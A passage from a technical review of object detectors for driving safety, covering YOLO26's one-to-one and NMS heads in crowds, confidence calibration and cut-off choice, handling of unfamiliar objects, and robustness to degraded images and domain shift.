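$$L=\alpha(t)\,L_{\text{many}}+\big(1-\alpha(t)\big)\,L_{\text{one}},\qquad \alpha(t)=0.8-0.7\,\frac{t}{E-1}$$

Here $t$ is the number of completed passes through the training data and $E$ is the planned total. The one-to-many head starts with 80% of the weight and ends with 10%. The two heads have equal weight about 43% of the way through training.

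| One-to-many weight, start → end | mAP of the one-to-one head |
|---|---|
| 0.5 → 0.5 | 46.4 |
| 1.0 → 0.1 | 46.4 |
| 1.0 → 0.2 | 46.4 |
| 1.0 → 0.3 | 46.3 |
| 0.9 → 0.1 | 46.3 |
| 0.8 → 0.1 | 46.7 |

The chosen schedule beats equal weights by 0.3 points, but much of that gain could be chance variation between training runs. Starting at 0.9 did no better than starting at 1.0, even though 0.9 is closer to the best setting.

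Progressive Loss also did little to close the gap between the heads. When Jocher and colleagues added the one-to-one head to their small model, that head scored 0.6 mAP points lower than the NMS head. The gap was 0.5 points after they introduced Progressive Loss, then grew to 0.8 in the finished model because later changes helped the NMS head more. Across the five released model sizes, the one-to-one head scores 0.6 to 0.8 points lower.

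The one-to-one head also returns at most 300 detections per image. That is enough for most street scenes, but in an image of 400 people it must miss at least 100. The NMS path has the same default limit. But during validation, Ultralytics' software raises the default limit if any image in the dataset contains more objects, so a test on crowds could run with a higher limit than the deployed system.

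### One-to-one heads in crowds

The one-to-one head's small average loss on COCO is weak evidence about its performance in crowds, where avoiding NMS should help most. Sun and colleagues trained two of their detectors on CrowdHuman. The miss rate in the table is averaged over several low false-alarm rates, and lower is better.

| Detector | Average precision at IoU 0.50 | Miss rate (%) | Recall (%) |
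|---|---|---|---|
| RetinaNet, ordinary training, with NMS | 81.7 | 57.6 | 88.6 |
| RetinaNet, one-to-one, no NMS | 90.8 | 49.3 | 98.1 |
| RetinaNet, one-to-one, with NMS | 86.3 | 49.9 | 93.2 |
| FCOS, ordinary training, with NMS | 86.1 | 55.2 | 94.3 |
| FCOS, one-to-one, no NMS | 90.7 | 48.2 | 97.6 |
| FCOS, one-to-one, with NMS | 86.0 | 49.0 | 92.3 |

Adding NMS to the one-to-one detectors cut recall by about five points, so NMS was removing correct detections of people. But it barely changed the miss rate, which suggests that many of those people had scores so low that a system with a high cut-off would have missed them anyway.

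*End-to-End Object Detection with Fully Convolutional Network* (2020) reports more mixed results, which show that removing NMS is not enough to make a detector good in crowds. Its one-to-one detector reached 96.3% recall on CrowdHuman, against 94.0% for ATSS with NMS, but its miss rate was worse, at 52.2% against 49.7%. It beat ATSS on both measures only after the researchers added an extra training loss and a filter that compares neighbouring features. DETR, which also works without NMS, did much worse than either, with 82.7% recall and a miss rate of 80.1%.

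A compromise is to let a few points per object count as partly positive during training. *One-to-Few Label Assignment for End-to-End Dense Detection* (2023) reports that this beat other single-stage detectors without NMS, and that the advantage was clearer on CrowdHuman than on COCO.

Nobody seems to have published a comparable crowd test of YOLOv10's or YOLO26's one-to-one head. The older results make it plausible that YOLO26's one-to-one head finds more overlapping people than its NMS head, but those detectors were trained on crowds and the released YOLO26 models were not. A buyer can run both heads from the same weights file on recorded crowd scenes and count misses separately for slight and heavy overlap. The test should also count duplicates, because nothing removes them from the one-to-one head's output. Neither head can separate two distant people if only one grid point responds to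 them, since each point predicts a single box.

According to *Ultralytics YOLO Evolution* (Sapkota and Karkee, 2025), the nano and small models of the next generation, YOLO27, will offer a choice between the two heads, with extra supervision in training to bring them closer together. The review still lists dense scenes among the open challenges for YOLO.

### A default that changed

The YOLO26 paper by Jocher and colleagues and an older version of Ultralytics' guide both describe the one-to-one head as the default. The current guide makes the one-to-many head with NMS the default, for accuracy, and users must set `nms=False` to get the one-to-one head. Ultralytics' *New Release*, the announcement of version 8.4.142, lists the same default and reports that the `nms` setting replaces the older `end2end` option. Scripts that set `end2end=True` still get the one-to-one head, but a script that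 relied on the old default can switch heads after a software update, even if its code and weights haven't changed.

The switch could change which people the detector misses in a crowd and how long it takes on a busy frame. A safety test must therefore record which path ran, along with the confidence cut-off, the IoU threshold and the detection limit. The test should record these on the deployed device, because exporting a model to some chip formats can also change the path. The shape of the output doesn't prove which path ran, since a table of 300 rows and six columns can come from the one-to-one head or from an exported model with NMS built in.

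## Confidence scores and unfamiliar objects

A detector keeps only the boxes whose confidence score is above a cut-off, so a safety function depends on what that score means. Training does not guarantee that a box with a score of 0.9 has a 90% chance of being correct. YOLO26's target scores reflect IoU rather than probability, so boxes that typically have an IoU of 0.6 will tend to score about 0.6, although nearly all of them count as correct at an IoU threshold of 0.50 and almost none at 0.75. Networks also tend to fit their training images better than new ones, which often makes their scores too high in use.

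### Measuring calibration

Calibration is the agreement between confidence scores and the observed share of correct detections. The usual measure, detection expected calibration error (D-ECE), sorts detections into bins by score and compares each bin's average score $\bar p_j$ with its precision:

$$\text{D-ECE}=\sum_{j}\frac{n_j}{n}\,\big|\bar p_j-\text{precision}_j\big|$$

Here $n_j$ is the number of detections in bin $j$ and $n$ is the total. Suppose a bin holds 1,000 detections with scores near 0.9, and 800 of them are correct. The precision is 0.8, so the gap between score and precision is about 0.1. If the detector made 10,000 detections in all, this bin adds about 0.01 to the D-ECE. Researchers usually multiply the D-ECE by 100, so the bin adds about one point.

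Detection expected calibration error (D-ECE) doesn't count misses, because a pedestrian without a box belongs to no confidence bin. If a detector outputs ten boxes for 100 pedestrians, each with a score of 0.9, and nine of the boxes are correct, its D-ECE is zero even though it misses 91 pedestrians.

Errors can also cancel within a bin. Suppose half of the 1,000 detections are small boxes, of which 350 are correct, and half are large boxes, of which 450 are correct. If all the scores were near 0.8, the gap would be zero, even though the scores would be 0.1 too high for small boxes and 0.1 too low for large ones. Lee, Park and Kang (2026), in *Box-conditional Hypothesis Testing for Out-of-Distribution Object Detection*, cite earlier findings that scores depend on a box's size and position, and that calibrating them separately by size improves detection. For a braking system, a separate D-ECE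 for small, distant pedestrians would be more useful than one figure for all boxes.

### Correcting the scores after training

Researchers try to improve calibration either by adding a term to the training loss or by correcting the trained detector's scores afterwards. Kuzucu, Oksuz and colleagues (2024) found in *On Calibration of Object Detectors* that the early comparisons favouring the added loss terms were faulty.

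Most of them computed D-ECE from detections with scores above 0.30, but computed average precision from the 100 highest-scoring boxes in each image. The two metrics therefore covered different sets of boxes, and neither set necessarily matches what a deployed detector outputs. The fixed cut-off also favoured certain methods. Cal-DETR, a detection transformer with a calibration term in its loss, scored best at 0.30, but a simple correction applied after training beat it at all other cut-offs.

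The comparisons also put the simple corrections at a disadvantage, because researchers had fitted them on Objects365 images for detectors trained on COCO. When Kuzucu and colleagues fitted one correction on Objects365, D-ECE rose from 12.8 to 14.2, but fitting it on held-out COCO images reduced D-ECE to 1.3.

Another apparent success, that of Cal-DETR, came from comparing it with a poorly trained ordinary detector. Earlier studies had trained the ordinary detector on Cityscapes with settings meant for COCO, which has about 40 times as many training images. With larger images and four times as much training, the ordinary detector's D-ECE fell from 13.8 to 2.9, lower than the 4.0 that Cal-DETR reached under the same conditions.

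The simplest correction, temperature scaling, multiplies the raw number behind each score by a constant $a$. Platt scaling also adds a constant $b$:

$$p_{\text{new}}=\sigma\big(a\,\sigma^{-1}(p)+b\big)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function that turns raw numbers into scores. With $a=0.63$ and $b=0$, a score of 0.9 becomes 0.8, which would correct the bin above. But temperature scaling cannot change a score of 0.5, because its raw number is zero. If only 35% of detections with that score are correct, correcting the score requires $b=-0.62$. Isotonic regression is more flexible and can fit any curve that never falls as the score rises.

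The table gives results on COCO for Deformable DETR, the transformer on which Cal-DETR builds. The tuned cut-offs differ by class.

| Method | D-ECE, cut-off 0.30 | D-ECE, tuned cut-offs | mAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 12.8 | 15.0 | 44.1 |
| Cal-DETR | 8.7 | 9.7 | 44.4 |
| Platt scaling | 0.9 | 2.4 | 44.1 |
| Isotonic regression | 1.3 | 2.6 | 44.1 |

Cal-DETR was the best of five special losses, one of which made D-ECE worse. The corrections probably did better than these losses because they learn from the detector's errors on images it hasn't trained on. They also take almost no compute and leave the boxes unchanged.

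However, a low D-ECE is weak evidence that a box fits well. Platt scaling tuned for D-ECE raised the error from 13.2 to 16.3 on a measure that also counts IoU. Kuzucu and colleagues prefer to match each score to the box's IoU, with zero for a false alarm. In one of their examples, two boxes on cars have IoUs of 0.74 and 0.48. The best scores under D-ECE at an IoU threshold of 0.50 are 1 and 0, while the best under their measure are 0.74 and 0.48, which give a planner more information about where the cars are.

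Isotonic regression reduced the error on this measure across 14 detectors, from a range of 10.6 to 34.4 down to a range of 6.7 to 8.9. These errors are averages over many boxes, and individual scores are still imprecise. Even Co-DETR, the best calibrated of the 14, gave scores that differed from the actual IoU by 19 points on average.

The correction also depends on conditions staying similar. On Cityscapes images with added fog, isotonic regression still cut the error from 18.5 to 10.0. On everyday photographs from another source, it raised the error slightly, from 16.4 to 17.2. A correction fitted in one city or season therefore needs checking in another.

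None of the 14 detectors was a YOLO, and published D-ECE figures for recent YOLO models are hard to find. The most similar detectors tested were ATSS, whose error fell from 19.1 to 8.5 after correction, and the detector from the Generalized Focal Loss paper, whose error fell from 13.7 to 8.3. Since the correction needs only scores and matches, it should work on YOLO26 too. YOLO26's two heads are trained on different numbers of positive examples, so each would need its own correction. Calibration has to be checked separately from accuracy, because a change that improves detection can worsen the scores. *The Paired Thermal Channel Is Two Orthogonal Axes* (2026), a study of person detection in infrared images, weighs a gain in detection against a loss in calibration for this reason.

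### Choosing a cut-off

Average precision can't help to choose a cut-off, because adding low-scoring boxes never reduces it. Kuzucu and colleagues instead choose the cut-off for each class that minimises the localisation-recall-precision error:

$$\mathrm{LRP}=\frac{N_{\text{false}}+N_{\text{missed}}+\sum E_{\text{loc}}}{N_{\text{false}}+N_{\text{missed}}+N_{\text{correct}}}$$

$E_{\text{loc}}$ runs from 0 to 1 and measures how loosely a correct box fits. This is a sensible default for general use, but it counts a miss and a false alarm equally, which a safety function usually shouldn't.

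If a miss costs $M$ and a false alarm costs $F$, ignoring a box that has probability $p$ of being correct costs $pM$ on average, and acting on it costs $(1-p)F$. Acting is therefore cheaper when:

$$p>\frac{F}{F+M}$$

The cut-off is 0.5 if a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, and 1/21, or about 0.05, if a miss is 20 times as bad. The table illustrates this with invented numbers for a well-calibrated detector and 1,000 pedestrians. Harm is measured in units of one false alarm.

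| Cut-off | Misses | False alarms | Cost if both count equally | Cost if a miss counts 20 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 120 | 40 | 160 | 2,440 |
| 0.25 | 70 | 130 | 200 | 1,530 |
| 0.10 | 45 | 260 | 305 | 1,160 |
| 0.05 | 38 | 350 | 388 | 1,110 |
| 0.02 | 35 | 450 | 485 | 1,150 |

The rule works only if the scores are calibrated near the cut-off. A D-ECE computed on boxes scoring above 0.30 does not measure calibration at 0.05. The last rows also show that lowering the cut-off cannot recover every missed pedestrian, because the detector produces no usable box for some of them at any score, as with many of the misses in *ContextShift*.

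Nobody can say exactly how many false alarms equal one injured pedestrian, so it is easier to start from the recall that the function needs for each class and distance. The cut-off can then be set to the highest value that achieves this recall on recordings from the intended roads, weather and light. The result should be confirmed on separate recordings, because a cut-off tuned and tested on the same data will look better than it is. Conformal methods can add a statistical guarantee to this procedure if the data meet certain assumptions.

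The next step is to count the false alarms. A camera at 30 frames per second produces 108,000 frames an hour, so one false alarm in 10,000 frames means about 11 an hour, which is far too many for emergency braking on single frames. If the required recall brings too many false alarms, raising the cut-off would push recall below the requirement, so the system needs a better detector or confirmation from other frames or sensors. It can also use several cut-offs, such as a low one for easing off the accelerator and a higher one for full braking.

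### Why detectors ignore or misname unknown objects

Calibration applies only to the classes in the training set. A road can also contain a mattress, a horse or a fallen ladder, and a detector that has no class for these can miss them or give them the wrong label.

When a detector misses an unfamiliar object, it is partly because training treats unlabelled objects as background. An object unlike anything in the training images may also activate few of the features that the class scores rely on.

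A detector gives an unfamiliar object the wrong label because the object resembles a known class. The detection head computes each class's raw score as a weighted sum of features. Training makes the "person" score high for people and low for everything else in the training images. If those images contain no horses, nothing lowers the "person" score for a horse, whose legs may activate many of the same features. The raw score also has no upper limit, so an unfamiliar object can score higher than a real person.

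Whether it is worse for a detector to mislabel an unfamiliar object or miss it depends on the application. A car can still brake correctly for a horse labelled "person", but it may hit the horse if the detector outputs no box. On a sorting line, a wrong label may do more harm than a missing one.

### Flaws in the usual benchmark

Researchers call objects outside the trained classes out-of-distribution, and most use the same benchmark to test how detectors handle them. They train a detector on Pascal VOC, which has 20 everyday classes, or on BDD100K, a set of driving images. They then run it on COCO and OpenImages photographs that are supposed to contain none of the trained classes, so every detection counts as wrong. A filter gives each detection a second score, which should separate known objects from unknown ones.

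AUROC and FPR95 summarise the result. AUROC is the probability that the filter ranks a random known detection above a random unknown one, so random ranking would score 50%. FPR95 is the share of unknown detections that the filter lets through when it is set to keep 95% of known ones.

Some of the benchmark's photographs contain objects of known classes, which its own condition rules out. Wu, He and colleagues (2025) searched the 1,852 OpenImages photographs with another detector and found known objects in 104 of them. They report this in *Revisiting Out-of-Distribution Detection in Real-time Object Detection*, which extends their conference paper *Mitigating Hallucinations in YOLO-based Object Detection Models*. Those 104 photographs account for many of the detections because detectors are good at finding known objects. About 13% of the supposed errors were on objects of known classes, which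 raised FPR95 by 9.9 points for Pascal VOC and 5.6 for BDD100K.

The opposite mistake affects the images of known objects. Some also contain unlabelled objects of unknown classes, such as penguins or camels, and a filter that correctly rejects a box on a camel is marked wrong. The filter then has to be more lenient to keep 95% of the "known" detections. Wu and colleagues estimate that 16.5% of the BDD100K images and 8.7% of the Pascal VOC images contain such objects, though these figures are approximate because they rely on a detector. Unusual members of known classes, such as oddly shaped birds, have a similar effect on the filter.

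Even with clean images, the benchmark would not measure the more dangerous failure, which is the detector ignoring an object. A filter processes only the boxes that a detector outputs, so an ignored object never affects AUROC or FPR95. In *FindMeIfYouCan*, Montoya, Gomez-Villa and colleagues (2025) found that a Faster R-CNN trained on BDD100K output no boxes for 59% of the OpenImages photographs.

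The researchers removed the overlapping images by hand and compared the detections with labels for the unknown objects. They also sorted the images by how closely they resembled the training classes. For a detector trained on dogs and horses, "near" objects include foxes and zebras. The table gives the results, as percentages of the labelled unknown objects, for YOLOv8 with GEN, a filter that uses only the class scores.

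| Training set | Unknown objects | Misnamed | Flagged as unknown | Ignored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pascal VOC | COCO, near | 27.2 | 16.5 | 56.3 |
| Pascal VOC | COCO, far | 14.2 | 10.1 | 75.7 |
| Pascal VOC | OpenImages, near | 23.4 | 11.0 | 65.6 |
| Pascal VOC | OpenImages, far | 9.5 | 6.9 | 83.6 |
| BDD100K | COCO, farther | 3.9 | 1.7 | 94.4 |
| BDD100K | OpenImages, farther | 3.2 | 2.0 | 94.8 |

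YOLOv8 left most unknown objects undetected in every group, and the less they resembled the training classes, the more it left undetected. On the COCO images for BDD100K, one filter reached an AUROC of 98.2%, but about 94% of the unknown objects had gone undetected, so no filter could evaluate them.

The last two rows probably overstate the danger on a road. COCO's labels include spoons and food, which a driving system does not need to report. An object also counts as ignored if the detector's box overlaps it too loosely. A fairer test for driving would use objects that lie on roads and are big enough to matter. Lowering the cut-off would pass more boxes to the filters but also cause more false alarms.

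### Training against look-alikes

To stop YOLOv10 from misnaming unfamiliar objects, Wu and colleagues trained it for 20 more passes on its original training images mixed with about 2,000 images they had collected of things that resemble the known classes. They treated everything in the new images as background. They then counted detections on two cleaned sets of 1,000 images each, at a cut-off of 0.25. Every detection in the table is an error. The KNN filter compares a detection's features with those of the most similar known detections.

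| Training set | Test images | Original | With filter | Retrained | Retrained, with filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pascal VOC | near | 946 | 443 | 326 | 134 |
| Pascal VOC | far | 440 | 174 | 131 | 60 |
| BDD100K | near | 701 | 363 | 133 | 80 |
| BDD100K | far | 666 | 371 | 85 | 47 |

For BDD100K, retraining alone removed 84% of the errors, and retraining plus the filter removed 91%. The filter adds 0.3 milliseconds. Accuracy on known objects fell by about one mAP point. The approach also worked on Faster R-CNN and RT-DETR.

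Retraining on a small number of images can make a specific mistake less common. The detector trained on BDD100K labelled horses as pedestrians more than 1,000 times in a set of about 900 horse photographs. Retraining with 100 other horse photographs cut these errors to roughly 300.

In a car, though, this retraining could make the detector less safe. The retrained detector makes fewer naming errors because it outputs fewer boxes, so it ignores objects it used to misname. A car that used to brake for a horse labelled "pedestrian" may now not brake at all. Using the horse photographs to train an extra class such as "animal" would instead keep the box and correct the name. Treating look-alikes as background makes more sense for posters and statues, where braking would be a mistake.

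It is also unclear whether retraining makes the detector miss more small pedestrians. Wu and colleagues report no noticeable loss on small objects, but the original model scored only 2.8 mAP on them, so the score had little room to fall.

With both remedies in place, the detector still labelled a monkey on grass as a bird, an offshore drilling platform as a boat and a sculpture of a bear in clothes as a person. The first two errors suggest that it relied on the surroundings, a weakness that detectors also show with known objects.

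### Comparing a box with similar boxes

Filters usually apply one threshold to all boxes, even though small boxes and boxes at the image border produce different features from other boxes when the object is familiar. In November 2026, Lee and colleagues proposed PLUM, a filter that compares each box only with known boxes that are similar in size and match it in whether they touch the image border.

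PLUM averages the features of the backbone's last stage inside the box and measures how far the result lies from the average of the nearest known class. It converts this distance to a score $S$, which is higher for a better fit, and adjusts it for the remaining effect of box size. It then ranks the score among $n$ reference scores $r_i$ from known boxes in the same group:

$$u=\frac{1+\#\{i: r_i\le S\}}{n+1}$$

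A low rank means that few comparable known boxes fit as badly. Faster R-CNN labelled one giraffe a horse with a confidence of 0.96, but the giraffe's rank was 0.002, compared with 0.92 for a real horse.

If PLUM flags every box with a rank of at most 0.05, it should wrongly flag at most about 5% of the known objects in each group. The table compares PLUM with a version that uses the same features but ranks all boxes together.

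| Training set | Ranking | AUROC (%) | Known objects wrongly flagged, lowest to highest group (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pascal VOC | One for all boxes | 74.2 | 0.05 to 20.1 |
| Pascal VOC | PLUM | 93.0 | 0.8 to 7.5 |
| BDD100K | One for all boxes | 94.4 | 0.0 to 36.6 |
| BDD100K | PLUM | 96.3 | 2.6 to 5.8 |

With one ranking, the filter would have rejected more than a third of the known objects in one BDD100K group, which is not visible in an average over all boxes. The choice of layer also affected the results. On Pascal VOC, AUROC fell from 93.0% with backbone features to 82.3% with neck features and 65.0% with features from near the end of the head. Lee and colleagues argue that layers built only to recognise known classes need not preserve what makes an unknown object different.

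PLUM still let through 14% to 44% of unknown detections when set to keep 95% of known ones. One zebra passed as a horse. Part of PLUM's success may come from differences between the datasets. In one of the four pairings, it could partly tell the two sets of images apart using background boxes that contained no object, with an AUROC of 73.5%.

Lee and colleagues tested Faster R-CNN and Deformable DETR, so the results may not carry over to YOLO. Distant objects would be especially difficult. The pedestrian at 100 m is a tenth of a cell wide on YOLO26's coarsest map, so features from that map would mostly describe the surroundings. PLUM is a filter, so it can't recover an object that has no box. A driving system should keep the boxes PLUM flags and treat them as obstacles of unknown type, because some will be real pedestrians.

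A separate model could provide a more independent check. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Objects through Class-Conditioned Inpainting* uses an image generator such as Stable Diffusion to look for conflicts between the picture and the detector's label. Running an image generator on every box would probably be too slow for braking, but it could help engineers search recorded drives for mislabeled objects.

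### Open-vocabulary detectors

An open-vocabulary detector takes its classes as input instead of fixing them in training. In YOLOE-26, the version of YOLO26 that accepts text, a user can type "mattress" and the model looks for regions whose features match the encoded word. It also accepts example images, which Jocher and colleagues recommend for objects that are hard to describe briefly, such as a new kind of industrial defect. A third mode needs no prompt. The largest model scores 40.6 average precision with text prompts on LVIS, a dataset with many rare classes.

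This helps when engineers learn of a missing class after training, because they can add a word instead of collecting and labelling thousands of images. But someone still has to think of the word. If the list contains "mattress" and "ladder" but not "exhaust pipe", the detector can miss the pipe or label it a ladder.

A very long list raises the risk of false alarms, because each word can trigger one. If each of 500 words caused a false alarm in one frame in 10,000, independently of the others, about 5% of frames would contain at least one. At 30 frames per second, that is more than one false alarm per second. The prompt-free mode removes the need to write a list, but the system must still decide which of the objects it finds are obstacles.

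Open-vocabulary detectors' scores also need correcting. On COCO's familiar classes, Kuzucu and colleagues measured calibration errors of 13.0 for GLIP and 13.8 for Grounding DINO, about the same as for Deformable DETR. Isotonic regression reduced both to 7.7. Their method fits a separate correction for each class, so it needs labelled examples of every class. If a class is added by name the day before deployment, there are no labelled examples to fit a correction, and nobody knows how reliable a score of 0.9 is for that class.

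Open-vocabulary models therefore shift much of the problem from what the training set contains to what the word list contains. They are already useful away from the vehicle. Wu and colleagues used YOLOE, the predecessor of YOLOE-26, to find and remove known objects from their test images, and a carmaker could use a similar model to search its recordings for rare obstacles. For braking, knowing whether something solid is in the path matters more than knowing its name, and a range sensor can help detect an object without naming it.

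## Degraded and manipulated images

A detector trained on thousands of pedestrians can still miss one in fog, in a country absent from its training data, or behind a pattern printed to prevent detection. Fog, noise, blur, darkness and camera faults degrade the image. A new country, season, camera or drawing style can leave the image sharp but unlike the training images, a problem researchers call domain shift. Manipulation is deliberate, so an attacker can search for the change that most impairs detection, and average accuracy is a poor measure of how well a detector withstands such a change.

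### Severity levels that don't match

Most robustness benchmarks apply artificial degradations to ordinary photographs at five severity levels. *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation* (Becker, Weiss and colleagues, 2026) combines three older collections into one benchmark, COCO-Degradation. It contains 19 degradations from corruption benchmarks, 24 from research on how people judge image quality, and 16 that imitate camera and circuit faults. Applying all 59 at five levels to 5,000 COCO images gives 1,475,000 test images.

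Level 3 is the third setting that each operation's designer chose, so it can mean a faint change or a drastic one. To compare the levels, the researchers measured how much each one alters the image. The table uses LPIPS, which compares the features that a neural network computes from the original and degraded images and is zero when there is no difference.

| Operation | Collection | Level 1 | Level 3 | Level 5 |
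|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian blur | Corruption benchmark | 0.171 | 0.402 | 0.544 |
| Gaussian blur | Image quality | 0.000 | 0.161 | 0.491 |
| Fog | Corruption benchmark | 0.206 | 0.311 | 0.404 |
| Fog | Camera faults | 0.155 | 0.481 | 0.690 |
| Colour saturation | Corruption benchmark | 0.112 | 0.083 | 0.337 |
| White-balance fault | Camera faults | 0.066 | 0.080 | 0.104 |
| Memory fault | Camera faults | 0.362 | 0.543 | 0.669 |

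Gaussian blur at level 3 in one collection is about as strong as at level 1 in another. Colour saturation is weaker at level 3 than at level 1, and the worst white-balance fault alters the image far less than the mildest memory fault. A supplier's claim that a detector "withstands level 3" is therefore very weak evidence of how much image degradation it can tolerate.

Some of the measurements look wrong. Five operations in the image-quality collection, including impulse noise and colour blocks, show no measured change at any level. Yet Becker, Weiss and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Aware Object Detection via Degradation Manifolds*, could distinguish the degraded images from the originals with an AUROC of 80% or more at every level. For JPEG compression at level 5, the published signal-to-noise ratio implies a typical error of about 240 on a brightness scale of 255, which is close to swapping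 black and white. Even heavy compression doesn't cause errors that large, so a software fault seems more likely. Anyone using the benchmark should look at some of the images first.

In both studies, as severity rose, the accuracy of YOLOv9, YOLOv10, YOLO11 and RT-DETR declined in much the same way. At the same nominal level, corruption-benchmark operations generally reduced accuracy more than image-quality ones, and some camera faults caused abrupt failures. The researchers show the four detectors' losses only in charts. Michaelis, Mitzkus and colleagues found in *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection* (2019) that corrupted images cut the accuracy of older detectors to between 30% and 60% of its normal value, which gives a rough idea of the size of such losses.

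The standard tests can also miss dangerous conditions. Becker and colleagues note that a detector may stay fairly stable up to level 5 and then decline sharply just beyond it. Their main experiments apply only one degradation at a time, whereas night driving combines several. In the dark, a camera needs a longer exposure, which adds motion blur, and it still collects less light, which adds noise. If a car turns at 20 degrees per second during a 30-millisecond exposure, the image from the camera with a focal length of 2,000 pixels blurs by about 21 pixels. Resizing the image to a width of 640 pixels reduces the blur to 7 pixels, which is still twice the width of the pedestrian at 100 m.

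### Noise and resizing

The software around a detector, such as the code that resizes its input images, can matter more than the choice of detector. In *YOLO Object Detectors for Robotics*, Niżeniec, Iwanowski and Gahbler (2026) trained YOLOv5, YOLOv8, YOLOv9, YOLOv10 and YOLO11 to find workshop tools on a plain background. They then added heavy noise that turned random pixels black or white. The versions averaged 22 to 29 mAP with the usual bilinear resizing and 75 to 79 with area resizing.

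Bilinear resizing typically computes each new pixel from only the four nearest old ones, even when it shrinks the image a lot. Area resizing averages every old pixel that the new one covers. If an image shrinks to a third of its width and height, each new pixel averages nine old ones, which cuts independent random noise to a third. Blurring a feature map before downsampling, the remedy for shift sensitivity in the backbone, works on a similar principle.

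The gain would probably be smaller in a street scene with normal camera noise, because this test used extreme noise and only 162 simple images. But changing the resizing method takes almost no effort, so it is worth trying on recordings from the intended camera. Resizing can only remove noise that is already in the image, as real camera noise is. In their COCO tests, Niżeniec and colleagues added the noise after resizing, so no resizing method could remove it.

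### Architecture, size or training

Niżeniec and colleagues found hardly any difference in robustness between YOLO versions, but on COCO the larger models were more robust than the smaller ones. In *OD-VIRAT*, Ullah, Khan and colleagues (2025) found larger gaps between designs on surveillance images. They trained five kinds of detector on daytime video frames, then applied noise, motion blur, artificial snow and an elastic distortion at all five levels.

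| Detector | Backbone | mAP, clean | mAP, corrupted | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOX nano | CSPDarkNet | 31.2 | 15.7 | 50% |
| YOLOX large | CSPDarkNet | 52.9 | 41.1 | 78% |
| RTMDet tiny | CSPNeXt | 27.1 | 13.6 | 50% |
| RTMDet large | CSPNeXt | 59.2 | 47.0 | 79% |
| RetinaNet | ResNet-101 | 70.8 | 44.8 | 63% |
| DETR | ResNet-101 | 53.3 | 34.3 | 64% |
| Deformable DETR, best version | ResNet-50 | 75.0 | 49.0 | 65% |

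RTMDet, YOLOX and RetinaNet are all single-stage detectors, but RetinaNet kept almost the same share of its accuracy as the two transformers. RetinaNet and both transformers use ResNet backbones, which suggests that the backbone or the training recipe matters more than whether the head is a transformer. The elastic distortion probably exaggerates every detector's accuracy loss, since benchmarks usually warp the image without moving the ground-truth boxes.

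The share of its score that a detector keeps on corrupted images can mislead a buyer. Deformable DETR lost a larger share than YOLOX large but still scored eight points higher on corrupted images. On small objects, though, its score fell from 64.9 to 30.7, below RetinaNet's 36.5. Buyers of a system that has to find distant people should therefore directly compare detectors' scores on small objects in corrupted images.

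The larger comparison in *SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH* (2025) also suggests that the backbone affects robustness. Its detection half, DetecBench, tested 61 detectors. Those with transformer backbones were generally the most robust to corruption, but one modern convolutional backbone, ConvNeXt-B, did about as well. Several detection transformers with a ResNet-50 backbone did very poorly. Model size had only a moderate effect. Detectors that were more accurate on clean images also tended to be more accurate on corrupted ones.

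DetecBench ranks detectors by their worst result across all corruptions at level 3, and every detector scored very low on this measure. Motion blur and fog that varied with the scene's depth made the detectors fail almost completely. Both are common on roads, so the benchmark gives no reason to trust even the top-ranked detector in these conditions without further tests.

Michaelis and colleagues found that adding images repainted in artistic styles to the training data, a method that makes classifiers rely less on texture, substantially reduced how much accuracy detectors lost on corrupted images. A carmaker can add these images without changing the detector's architecture or slowing it down.

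### New places and styles

COCO-O tests how detectors handle domain shift, using the COCO classes. According to *GramLoop* (2026), it contains 6,782 images from six domains, including bad weather, sketches, cartoons and tattoos. Mao, Chen and colleagues introduced the benchmark in *COCO-O* (2023) and found that a Faster R-CNN lost 55.7% of its accuracy on it. They tested more than 100 detectors and concluded that the backbone mattered most for robustness, while the DETR design did not improve robustness and could even reduce it.

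Detectors that learn from text as well as images do better, though the reason is hard to isolate. *RT-DETR-World* (2026) compares an open-vocabulary version of RT-DETR with YOLO-World using a measure called effective robustness:

$$\mathrm{ER}=\mathrm{AP}_{\text{COCO-O}}-0.45\,\mathrm{AP}_{\text{COCO}}$$

A detector that keeps exactly 45% of its COCO accuracy scores zero. The last column below applies the formula to the published accuracies.

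| Model | COCO | COCO-O | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO-World v2.1, medium | 43.8 | 16.7 | −3.0 |
| YOLO-World v2.1, large | 46.0 | 27.3 | 6.6 |
| RT-DETR-World, small | 43.0 | 34.9 | 15.6 |

The small transformer clearly beats the large YOLO-World on unusual images, despite a lower score on ordinary ones. But the two families also differ in training data and in how they use text, so the result doesn't show that transformers are inherently more robust. The two YOLO-World models are 2.2 points apart on COCO but 10.6 apart on COCO-O, and size alone seems unlikely to explain the larger gap.

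For a car, a change of country is a more relevant test than tattoos or cartoons. In *SULAND_v2*, Lekhak, Pulakurthi and colleagues (2026) trained 35 detector configurations to find replica landmines in images from Italy and tested them on images from the United States, where the viewpoint, terrain and appearance of the mines also differed. On the Italian images, the small YOLOv12 was best, with an average precision of 90.8 at an IoU threshold of 0.50. On the American images, the large RF-DETR was best, with 79.9. A buyer who had tested only on the Italian images would therefore have picked the wrong detector for the American ones. RF-DETR's large pretrained backbone may explain its lead, which would fit the results on corruption. It still missed about a third of the American mines, with a recall of 67.5%.

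In the earlier version of this test, the annotators had swapped the labels for the two mine types in the American images. Correcting the labels raised YOLOv8's average score on those images by about 25 points.

Confidence scores give little warning of domain shift. *Monte Carlo Stochastic Depth for Uncertainty Estimation in Deep Learning* (2026) ran Faster R-CNN, YOLOv8x and RT-DETRx on COCO-O several times per image, randomly switching off parts of the network, and measured how uncertain the averaged class scores were. Accuracy dropped sharply from the weather images to the tattoo images, while uncertainty rose only slightly. Uncertainty rose least in YOLOv8x and RT-DETRx, which, according to the paper, hints at overconfidence.

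### Synthetic fog and real weather

Whether synthetic tests predict real losses depends partly on how they imitate the weather. Fog hides distant objects more than near ones. If $V$ is the visibility, the distance at which only 5% of an object's contrast remains, then the contrast at distance $d$ is approximately:

$$C(d)=C_0\,e^{-3d/V}$$

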